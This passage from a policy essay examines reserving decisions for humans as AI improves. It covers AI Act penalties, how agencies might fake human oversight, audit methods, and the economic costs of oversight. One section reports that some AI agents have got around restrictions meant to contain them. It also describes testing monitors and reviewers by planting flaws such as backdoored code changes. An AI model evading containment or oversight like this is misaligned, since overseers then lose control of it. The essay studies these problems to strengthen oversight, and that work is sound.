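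A veto over individual decisions would then do more harm than good if caseworkers used it whenever they disagreed. If their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would disagree with it on about 50,000 applications a year and be right on about 95 of them. A veto might still make sense if caseworkers could use it only to turn a refusal into a payment. Their mistakes would then cost public money but wouldn't leave a family without help.

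People can sometimes judge a system by its results even when they can't judge its decisions. No grandmaster can reliably check the moves of the best chess programs, but anyone can count how many games the programs win. The agency could likewise find out how many refused applicants later lost their homes. Judging by results works less well for functions whose results take years to appear, such as setting interest rates, because by then many other things will have affected the economy.

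Choosing the goals remains a sensible job for people, because benefits policy has no fixed goal as chess does. How much hardship the public should pay to relieve depends on what people want, and they can still choose a definition of hardship even if a machine is better at applying it. But they need to know enough about applicants' lives to foresee what a definition would do. Officials who never see a claim might choose badly, or adopt whatever threshold the system proposed. It could therefore be worth having the people who write the rules decide some claims by hand, even if they are less accurate than the machine.

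The right to withdraw the system becomes harder to use as the system improves. Even if the agency could find enough caseworkers, going back to them would raise mistakes from 100 a year to 50,000, and few ministers would do that on a suspicion. But in an emergency, people only need to do better than no service at all. The Ukrainian crews restored power even though they were surely slower than working software.

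Some processes can fail within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. Bainbridge argued that such a process needs reliable automatic protection, and that if nobody can provide it and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. In such a case, the authority that still makes sense is the one Muller put first, deciding whether to use AI at all. People have to use that authority before they hand the function over.

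## Can a reservation be enforced?

Suppose a law says that only a caseworker may refuse a claim for hardship payments. A benefits agency could break that law by formally delegating the decision, setting its software to send refusals without a signature. Formal delegation would leave documents such as a contract, a minister's order or a list of who may approve what. If the agency instead let the software decide in practice while a caseworker still signed each refusal, the only document would be one stating that a human decided.

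An inspector can find formal delegation by reading the documents. De facto delegation is much harder to prove, because a caseworker who thinks a case through and agrees with the system leaves the same file as one who approves its output without thinking.

EU law has a separate rule that roughly fits each breach. As Baum and Laux read it, the GDPR's restriction on "solely" automated decisions concerns whether a human took part, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that oversight be effective. Effectiveness is the more demanding standard and is also harder to check. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, points out that a regulator is no better able than a client to verify whether a person can override a system. An agency can easily show an inspector the override button, but it cannot so easily show whether a tired caseworker would press it.

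### When does evasion pay?

An organisation that cares only about money has a reason to break a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a company saves €5 million by letting software make reserved decisions, and the fine is €15 million, the chance of detection must be above one in three to deter it. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover is €300 million, so the chance of detection needs to be above only about 1.7% to deter it from seeking the same saving.

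A law reserving functions for humans could copy the AI Act's fines. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current version of Article 99, which sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that breach their duties as providers or deployers, including those on human oversight. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for using AI in a way the Act bans, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators false or misleading information.

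The maximum fine for misleading regulators looks too low for large companies. Suppose the €10 billion company has breached its oversight duties and an honest answer has a 50% chance of exposing the breach. Its expected fine is €150 million. If a lie cuts the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected fine falls to €80 million, even if exposure then brings the maximum fine for both offences.

Small companies face the lower of the two ceilings on fines. A software supplier with a turnover of €40 million would pay at most €1.2 million for breaching its oversight duties, so a breach that earned it €2 million would be profitable even if it were certain to be caught. Lawmakers had good reason not to bankrupt small firms, but a small firm can supply a system that decides a million benefit claims.

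A company's savings also accumulate until it is caught. If it saves €5 million a year for four years, it gains €20 million, more than the €15 million ceiling. Regulators may consider the gain, the duration and the intent when they set a fine, but the fine can't exceed the ceiling and may well be far below it. A company that is caught can also lose customers and contracts, so this comparison somewhat understates the risk.

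The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, added a stronger penalty for some cases. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, may fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until it admits inspectors, answers questions or obeys an order. For the €10 billion company, that is up to about €1.4 million a day, a hundred times what it gains from the breach. But somebody has to suspect a breach first. The AI Office is also responsible mainly for companies that build both a system and the model behind it, and for systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

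A more basic problem, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the greater the incentive to circumvent it. If better AI raises the company's saving from €5 million to €12 million, a €15 million fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above 80%. Once the saving passes €15 million, the fine is too small even if detection is certain. A fixed fine therefore deters less as AI improves. A fine of three times the gain would keep the detection threshold at one in three, though the regulator would have to work out the gain.

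### What AI companies would have to disclose

The most detailed plan for detecting both kinds of breach concerns the companies that build AI. In a November 2026 paper, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set up a task force to write a reporting standard.

Each company would disclose which consequential decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model inside the company or shutting down AI agents. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but hasn't specified which.

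To show that people make these decisions, the company would have someone mix deliberately flawed AI proposals in with the genuine ones, and would report the share of flawed proposals that staff override. It would also describe any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision. These disclosures could reveal breaches that nobody at the company chose, since some agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them.

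Pistillo and colleagues want similar tests of ordinary review. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US regulators already require such tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must analyze samples without being told the results the tester expects. AI companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

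Companies would also report how long it takes to flag an agent's action, begin reviewing it and fix the problem. A government could take lengthening delays as a sign that reviewers are overwhelmed. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing about 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency.

The remaining measures concern who sets the direction of research. Companies would grade AI's autonomy in each type of task from 0 to 5, and report how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking permission. They would also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because an average can hide this. If ten projects have ten tasks each and AI leads 26 of the 100, it could be leading two or three tasks in every project, or all ten in two projects and six elsewhere.

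These are good measures, but the company should also report how often staff reject sound proposals, because a manager who rejected every proposal would override 100% of the flawed ones. The override score will also be unreliable for rare decisions. If testers plant five flawed proposals a year, managers who catch only half of them in the long run will still catch at least four in about one year out of five.

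The list of reserved decisions is easier to game because companies would write their own, and a company that reserves no decisions would have no breaches to report. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers develop a common classification of consequential decisions, which would at least make it easier to notice when a company's list is short. The classification could include decisions to weaken the oversight of AI agents, which an existing classification of AI research tasks leaves out.

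Pistillo and colleagues also want independent or government assessors to check what companies report. They note that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence is redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

### Catching a signature without a decision

An audit of the benefits agency would catch formal delegation quite easily. The auditor would compare the list of reserved decisions with the contracts and the software's permissions, and look for refusals that no person could have approved.

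The auditor can look for de facto delegation by checking how often people disagree with the system. On the error rates assumed earlier, a caseworker who judges independently will disagree with it on about 68 of every 1,000 applications, so a sample of 10,000 should contain about 680 disagreements. If caseworkers form their own view in only one case out of twenty, the sample will contain about 34. A gap that large would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping, provided the agency recorded each caseworker's view before she saw the recommendation. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends in a non-binding guide that systems log both their own proposal and the person's final action. Such a log is useful, but it doesn't include the person's view before seeing the proposal.

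Managers who know that auditors look for disagreement can demand more of it. Busy caseworkers may then overturn a few recommendations at random, which would improve the statistics but harm applicants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. This works less well if the system also drafts the reasons. An auditor could instead ask a caseworker in person why she refused a particular claim last week. The AI Office's inspectors have the power to question staff this way at the companies they supervise.

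A caseworker can easily fake the time record for a single case by leaving the file open while doing something else, but the total is much harder to fake. If the agency reports that its staff spent an hour on each of 320,000 reserved decisions, it needs 320,000 working hours, and its fifty caseworkers have only 80,000. An auditor could discover this from the payroll without opening a file. Such a shortfall would show that the agency's account was false, although sufficient hours wouldn't prove that staff spent them thinking about the decisions.

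The most direct way to test whether people notice bad recommendations is to plant some. AESIA's guide describes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately proposes, for example, an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income. The guide restricts this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. But people who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual. The airport method avoids both problems by showing screeners fictitious weapons during live work. A benefits agency could likewise put invented applicants in the live queue, so that no real family would lose money if a caseworker missed the error.

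The agency could game this test by planting absurd errors or by warning staff when to expect them, so an outside body should write the cases and choose the dates. Planted errors may also make caseworkers distrust the system, as Bainbridge warned. Giving caseworkers files without any recommendation would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't reveal whether they defer to a bad one. A small number of planted errors is probably worth the loss of trust.

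Personal liability works best against formal delegation, because somebody has to sign the order or the contract. American law offers a model for extending it. Since 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A similar law could require the head of the benefits agency to certify each year that people made the reserved decisions and had enough time to make them. The law would have to name her post, because she might otherwise try to pass the job to a deputy.

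Making caseworkers liable for their mistakes could easily backfire by pushing them to follow the system's recommendations. A caseworker who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong bears the blame alone, while one who follows it can say that she relied on the approved tool. It makes more sense to place liability on whoever decides that each claim gets 4.8 minutes.

Caseworkers know how long they really spend on a file, so they can blow the whistle on de facto delegation that the records don't show. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But an employer may ignore their warnings. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Australia's Robodebt scheme, warned senior officials about it in 2017, and the automated debt notices continued for more than two years.

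Employees also can't report what they haven't noticed, such as the agent's influence in the coin-flip trial, and each job the agency automates leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Measuring human influence

Inspecting one agency at a time could miss a loss of influence across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much people still decide. For the economy, they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content is created by people. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

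Unsupervised spending is probably the easiest of these to measure, because payments leave records and a company can check which ones a human approved. A company could still hide the change by having someone approve a whole month's payments with one click.

The fraction of decisions that AI "mainly" makes would be the most useful figure and the hardest to get. A survey of managers would miss any influence they hadn't noticed. Statisticians could instead use the coin-flip trial's method, randomly varying which of two defensible options the AI recommends and measuring how often the final decision changes. If it nearly always changes, the human has little influence, even if they formally make the decision. Companies would have to consent to this, and they may not want to experiment on their own major decisions.

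None of these figures would enforce anything by itself. Kulveit and colleagues say it is still an open research question at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised. Without a known threshold, a government that learned that 40% of major corporate decisions were made mainly by AI wouldn't know whether it was too early to worry or too late to act. But if the share had risen from 10% to 40% in two years, the government would know that rules requiring human decisions weren't working.

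### When the state breaks its own rule

EU member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). If a benefits agency breaks the rules, another authority of the same state will usually investigate.

Public agencies may be exempt from the fines, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine its public bodies. The 2026 amendments didn't change this. If a state rules out such fines, the agency can save €5 million without risking one, however likely it is to be caught. The EU's own institutions do face fines, but the law firm CMS puts the ceiling at €750,000 for most breaches. Even a large fine would be a poor remedy, because it would move public money from one budget to another and could leave the agency with fewer caseworkers.

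The duties for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions apply from December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use by then, providers and deployers may have until August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner.

Bodies that don't answer to the minister are more promising enforcers. A national audit office reports to parliament and already knows how to compare caseloads with staffing. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can demand documents under the AI Act. Since July, however, they have had to request them through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That authority must obtain the documents from the agency if necessary, so a slow or timid regulator could delay these requests.

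People whose claims the agency refused have the best reason to enforce a reservation. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the regulator under Article 85 of the AI Act. Article 86 entitles many people affected by a high-risk system to an explanation of its role in the decision, though not where the system manages critical infrastructure. The agency could truthfully answer that the system made a recommendation and a caseworker decided.

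Courts could do more if the law made a refusal invalid unless a person had really decided it. The agency would then have to decide the claim again, which would help the applicant more than a fine would. Legal action helped to end Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the government agreed to refund hundreds of millions of dollars. But the rule would only weakly deter agencies if each applicant had to sue separately. If one in ten did, the agency would have to redo only a tenth of the work it had avoided, so a court would need the power to reopen every similar refusal.

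Applicants would also struggle to prove what happened inside the agency. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have adapted civil procedure rules to problems of evidence about AI, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that no successor has been proposed. A law on reserved functions could solve much of this problem by putting the burden of proof on the agency. If the agency couldn't show that a caseworker had the time and original documents to reach her own view, the court would treat the refusal as the machine's and cancel it.

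## What would reserving functions cost, and who would pay?

The delay caused by reserving work for people depends heavily on how much of the process has to wait for them. Suppose a process takes people 100 days and AI can do any step of it 100 times faster. If people keep 10 days' worth of the work, the other 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the process takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times as fast as before. If people keep only one day's worth, it takes 1.99 days, which is about 50 times as fast.

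### Where the human sits

If a share h of the original time stays at human speed and the rest runs s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a share h of the work is reserved for humans, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/h, however fast the machine gets. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program will run on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to human judgment. With 10% of the work reserved, the limit is 10, so increasing the machine's speed-up from 100 times to 1,000 times raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9.

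A fixed reservation also gives up a larger share of the possible speed as AI gets faster. If people keep 1% of the work, the process runs about 8% slower than full automation when the machine is 10 times faster than people, half as fast when it is 100 times faster, and 91% slower when it is 1,000 times faster.

The formula assumes that the steps run in sequence, with the machine waiting while a person works, but often the machine doesn't have to wait. The hypothetical benefits agency's software can go on to the next claim while a caseworker considers the last one, and a hundred caseworkers can consider a hundred claims at once. An auditor can sample last month's decisions without delaying anyone. In these cases human work still costs wages but adds much less time. The formula fits better where each step depends on the result of the one before, as when researchers must see one experiment's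 outcome before choosing the next.

Liang also argues that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task. People have to specify what they want wherever the AI can't guess it, then check the output and correct the errors, and he assumes that each of these takes roughly constant effort per decision. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but doubling the task still doubles the total. In his simulations, where specifying one decision takes one unit of effort, a task in which 30% of the decisions are unfamiliar takes 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a more capable one.

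These are illustrations rather than measurements, and Liang admits that he built the proportionality into his assumptions, one of which is that decisions are independent of each other. He accepts that human effort could fall by a large factor if one high-level instruction settles many later decisions. A definition of "serious hardship" is an instruction of that kind.

The benefits agency example shows how large the factor can be. Suppose an hour of staff time costs €40, and ten officials need four weeks to choose a hardship threshold. As before, the agency gets a million applications a year, including 200,000 hardship claims, and the system can't approve 120,000 of the others.

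| What people do | Hours in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the hardship threshold | 1,600 | €64,000 |
| Decide 5% of claims without AI, to stay in practice | 50,000 | €2 million |
| Sign every decision after 4.8 minutes | 80,000 | €3.2 million |
| Decide every hardship claim, at an hour each | 200,000 | €8 million |
| Decide every hardship claim and every refusal | 320,000 | €12.8 million |
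| Decide every claim | 1,000,000 | €40 million |

Choosing the threshold and keeping staff in practice would together cost about €2.1 million, roughly a twentieth of the cost of having people decide every claim and less than the agency now spends on hurried signatures. A power to veto the whole system causes no delay until somebody uses it, but if that happened, practice alone wouldn't give the agency enough people to take over the full caseload. Reserving goals and vetoes is therefore far cheaper than reserving every case, and those who think a person must answer for each refusal need to justify the extra cost.

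There are few good measurements of what human review costs. In a study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the AI Act's costs years before any company had to comply. Their breakdown, repeated in SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics*, attributes €7,764 of the €29,277 annual cost for one AI model to human oversight. DataGuidance reports that the total is roughly 17% of the investment in an average AI product, so oversight would be between 4% and 5% of that investment.

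At €40 an hour, €7,764 pays for 194 hours of work, or 0.7 seconds for each of the agency's million applications. The estimate may be reasonable for someone who monitors a system and can stop it, but it is almost no help in estimating the cost of having people decide cases.

### Weak links in a whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies the same problem for a whole economy. It treats production as a set of tasks in which more of one does little to make up for less of another. Every task is therefore a potential "weak link", and even with unlimited output of most tasks, total output stays finite if people still do the rest slowly.

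One preliminary estimate is that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower. This is a strong reason to be wary of reserving work broadly for humans. The researchers identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic", but the estimate would have to be far too high before a general freeze on new automation looked economically acceptable.

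Their forecasts vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links have been automated. In the first case, reserving a few functions would cost little because many other tasks would be holding growth back anyway. In the second, a law that permanently kept an essential function at human speed could prevent the explosion.

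People whose work is automated can move to the reserved tasks, however, so reserving tasks limits output less than Amdahl's law suggests. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 growth model of AI research, unlimited computing power can raise research capacity to at most L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Here L is human labour, 1 − α is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If σ is 0.5 and people keep 10% of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times what they could produce alone, compared with 10 times under Amdahl's law.

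This works for hardship claims, which the agency can share among more caseworkers. But adding people wouldn't speed up a decision that one cabinet has to make, though such decisions tend to be few.

### Could the states that reserve least become the strongest?

A country that reserves many functions for humans might be freer than its neighbours but lose power relative to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those that cede control to AI, and possibly to become uncompetitive. States could face the same pressure, since a larger economy can pay for more weapons, computing power and influence abroad.

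Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One reserves many functions for people and grows by 2% a year, while the other reserves almost none and grows by 5%. After 24 years the second economy is twice the size of the first, and after 50 years it is more than four times the size. If this happened widely, the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least say. Their citizens might not notice, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, they could grow richer while losing influence.

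The loss depends heavily on the gap in growth rates that reservations create. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. If AI raised it only to 2.5%, then even if reservations cancelled the whole gain, an economy without them would take about 142 years to become twice as large as one with them that started at the same size. A society could reasonably accept that loss, but would find it much harder to accept having an economy half the size of a hostile neighbour's within a generation.

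The economic cost also depends on which functions a country reserves. Having people decide criminal verdicts and benefit refusals probably affects growth very little, because companies don't wait for those decisions. Reserving investment, logistics or AI research for people could slow the economy considerably. A state that wants to protect its citizens' influence without slowing growth much should therefore start with the coercive powers of government. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that if people lose influence in the economy, their influence over the state eventually weakens too.

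Some of the faster country's growth might also be illusory. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit real growth, because machines get cheaper much faster than checking does. They predict that companies will profit from using AI without checking it, while society bears many of the losses when it goes wrong. Measured output could then rise while people got less of what they wanted. This prediction is theoretical, and a rival's unchecked AI may work well, so it would be unwise to count on the rival's failure.

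### A test case: the Digital Omnibus

The EU faced a mild version of this problem when it amended the AI Act in 2026. The Commission had proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. According to the explanatory memorandum, it did so because member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities and the technical standards that companies needed for high-risk systems weren't ready. The Commission feared that these delays would raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

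Competitiveness was also an open motive. A European Parliament briefing on the proposal traces the wider simplification programme to worries that regulation puts EU companies at a disadvantage "compared to other blocs". The Commission considered the amendments technical, so it didn't carry out a separate impact assessment.

Industry groups mostly welcomed the proposal, and two telecoms associations wanted a longer delay. Civil society organisations and trade unions had called on the EU not to reopen the Act. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and several other changes, including a weaker duty to train staff who work with AI. Europe's data protection authorities supported the general aim but also opposed weakening the training duty. The EESC broadly supported the Commission.

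The European Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, according to the official record of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in certain regulated products.

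The complaint about standards was justified. Marcelin reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management, came out only in October 2026. Companies could have complied without the standards, but they would have been less sure that they had done enough.

The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Even the higher figure is only about 45 cents for each person in the EU. Human oversight is only one of the duties that the timetable delayed. The largest single saving, €222.75 million a year, came from weakening the training duty.

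Earlier forecasts of the Act's cost had been far higher. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, predicted that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the Commission's cost study, replied that the Center had counted far too much of the economy as high-risk. Businesses can't have been paying the predicted €10.9 billion a year by 2025, since the high-risk duties still don't apply. But the Commission now says that some of its original estimates may have been too low.

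The Omnibus is weak evidence of a race to the bottom, because lawmakers postponed the oversight duties without changing them and added two bans. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and leave the Act's overregulation in place. But Article 14 doesn't reserve any function for people, and it costs little by the Commission's estimates. If lawmakers delay a duty that light partly for competitiveness, a law requiring people to decide every mortgage refusal would probably meet much stronger resistance.

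### Can reserving functions pay for itself?

The EESC claimed in 2017 that human-centred rules could help European business. In its press release on human-in-command, it suggested that a European certification or label for AI could give the EU a competitive advantage. Muller compared such rules to standards for food and household appliances.

The EESC's claim is plausible where the buyer bears the risk. A hospital that might have to compensate patients has a good reason to pay more for certified diagnostic software. The claim is less plausible for the benefits agency, whose applicants can't apply to a better-certified competitor instead. Foreign companies could also earn the label, so European companies might not keep any advantage for long. Nine years after the EESC made the claim, the standards that would support such a label are mostly unfinished, so nobody knows yet whether buyers will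 pay for it.

Reserving functions can also save money by preventing failures. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) thinks oversight should cost a little up front and save a great deal later. She describes companies that dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI, then rehired them as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise it. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no total for the losses that oversight prevents.

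Having caseworkers decide all hardship claims and refusals costs the benefits agency €9.6 million a year more than the present signatures. If a failure on the scale of Australia's Robodebt would cost €500 million, reserving these decisions would pay for itself by cutting the chance of one by about two percentage points a year, a modest reduction. But such a failure repeats the same mistake in thousands of cases, so auditors might find it by examining a few hundred files, for far less money. Preventing failures is therefore a good reason to have people do some of the work, but a weak reason to have them decide every case.

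Jones argues that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers, because damaging a single essential link can do great harm. He gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. This is a reason to spend more on human control of payments or electricity than their share of the economy would justify, provided people can act fast enough to help.

Rules that bind all competitors equally remove much of the commercial objection. A bank that pays for an hour of human judgment before each mortgage refusal loses business to banks that don't, unless the law requires it of every bank. Suppose that hour costs €40 and banks refuse one application in five. They would recover the cost by charging about €10 more for each mortgage they grant, which few borrowers would notice. But equal rules at home don't help exporters, whose foreign rivals may not have to follow them.

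### When the human is worse

Reserving decisions for people may do the most harm to those it is supposed to protect. If the system errs in 2% of cases and unaided caseworkers err in 5%, as assumed earlier, having caseworkers decide the 320,000 hardship claims and refusals adds about 9,600 mistakes a year. If the system improves to 100 mistakes per million decisions, the number of added mistakes rises to nearly 16,000. Some of these mistakes will be overpayments, but others will leave an eligible family with nothing.

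Applicants also lose out if the government passes the law without providing the staff. The fifty caseworkers could decide only 80,000 of the 320,000 claims in the first year, leaving 240,000 people still waiting at the end of it. Such delays appeal to finance ministries because they never appear in the budget.

It is unfair that everyone shares the benefit of keeping officials accountable and able to govern without the machine, while a few thousand people bear the extra mistakes, and most of them never find out. The agency could let each applicant choose between a person and the system, so that people who value a human decision would accept the higher risk of error themselves. But if nearly everyone chose the system, the agency would lose the skills it needs to take the function back, and keeping those skills is a large part of the reason for reserving it.

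A better compromise would give caseworkers a second opinion from the system before they issue a refusal. That would catch some of their mistakes without giving the system the final decision. The case for reserving a decision is weak where even this would leave people much worse off than letting the system decide, as it might in medicine if doctors still missed treatable cancers.

### Who could share the bill?

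A government could subsidise the human work that the law requires. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people face payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI has few equivalent costs. If €10 of the €40 hourly cost is tax, waiving it for reserved work would close a quarter of the gap without paying companies directly. But a company paid for each human decision has a reason to produce signatures as cheaply as possible, so the government would have to test the quality of the decisions as well as count them.

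Catalini and colleagues would have the public pay for resources that many companies can share, such as reliable test data and the infrastructure for checking AI. This is probably a better use of public money than paying for each decision, since one good set of test cases can serve every bank in the country. Catalini and colleagues also want companies that deploy unchecked AI to bear the full cost of rare disasters, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

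International agreement is the only remedy that directly addresses rivalry between states. The nuclear powers have promised human control over launch decisions, but they gave up little, and nobody can verify that they keep the promise. An agreement to reserve investment decisions or AI research would require governments to give up much more, and each would suspect the others of cheating. Agreements are most likely to last when the reserved function is narrow enough that a government would gain little by breaking them.

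A country or bloc with a large market can act without waiting for an international agreement. The EU could require a human decision before any lender refuses credit to someone living in the EU, wherever the lender keeps its staff or servers. Foreign lenders would have to comply or give up about 450 million potential customers. The AI Act already relies on this kind of leverage, and McClune expects that most global companies will have to comply with it by December 2027.

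Conditions on market access have limits. If a small country tried the same thing, lenders might leave. Trading partners could also challenge the rule as disguised protection, especially if it were stricter for foreign companies than for domestic ones. Such conditions also apply only to what foreign companies want to sell in that market. The EU can influence how an American bank treats a borrower in Lisbon, but it can't use access to its mortgage market to decide how many people remain in charge of another country's army.
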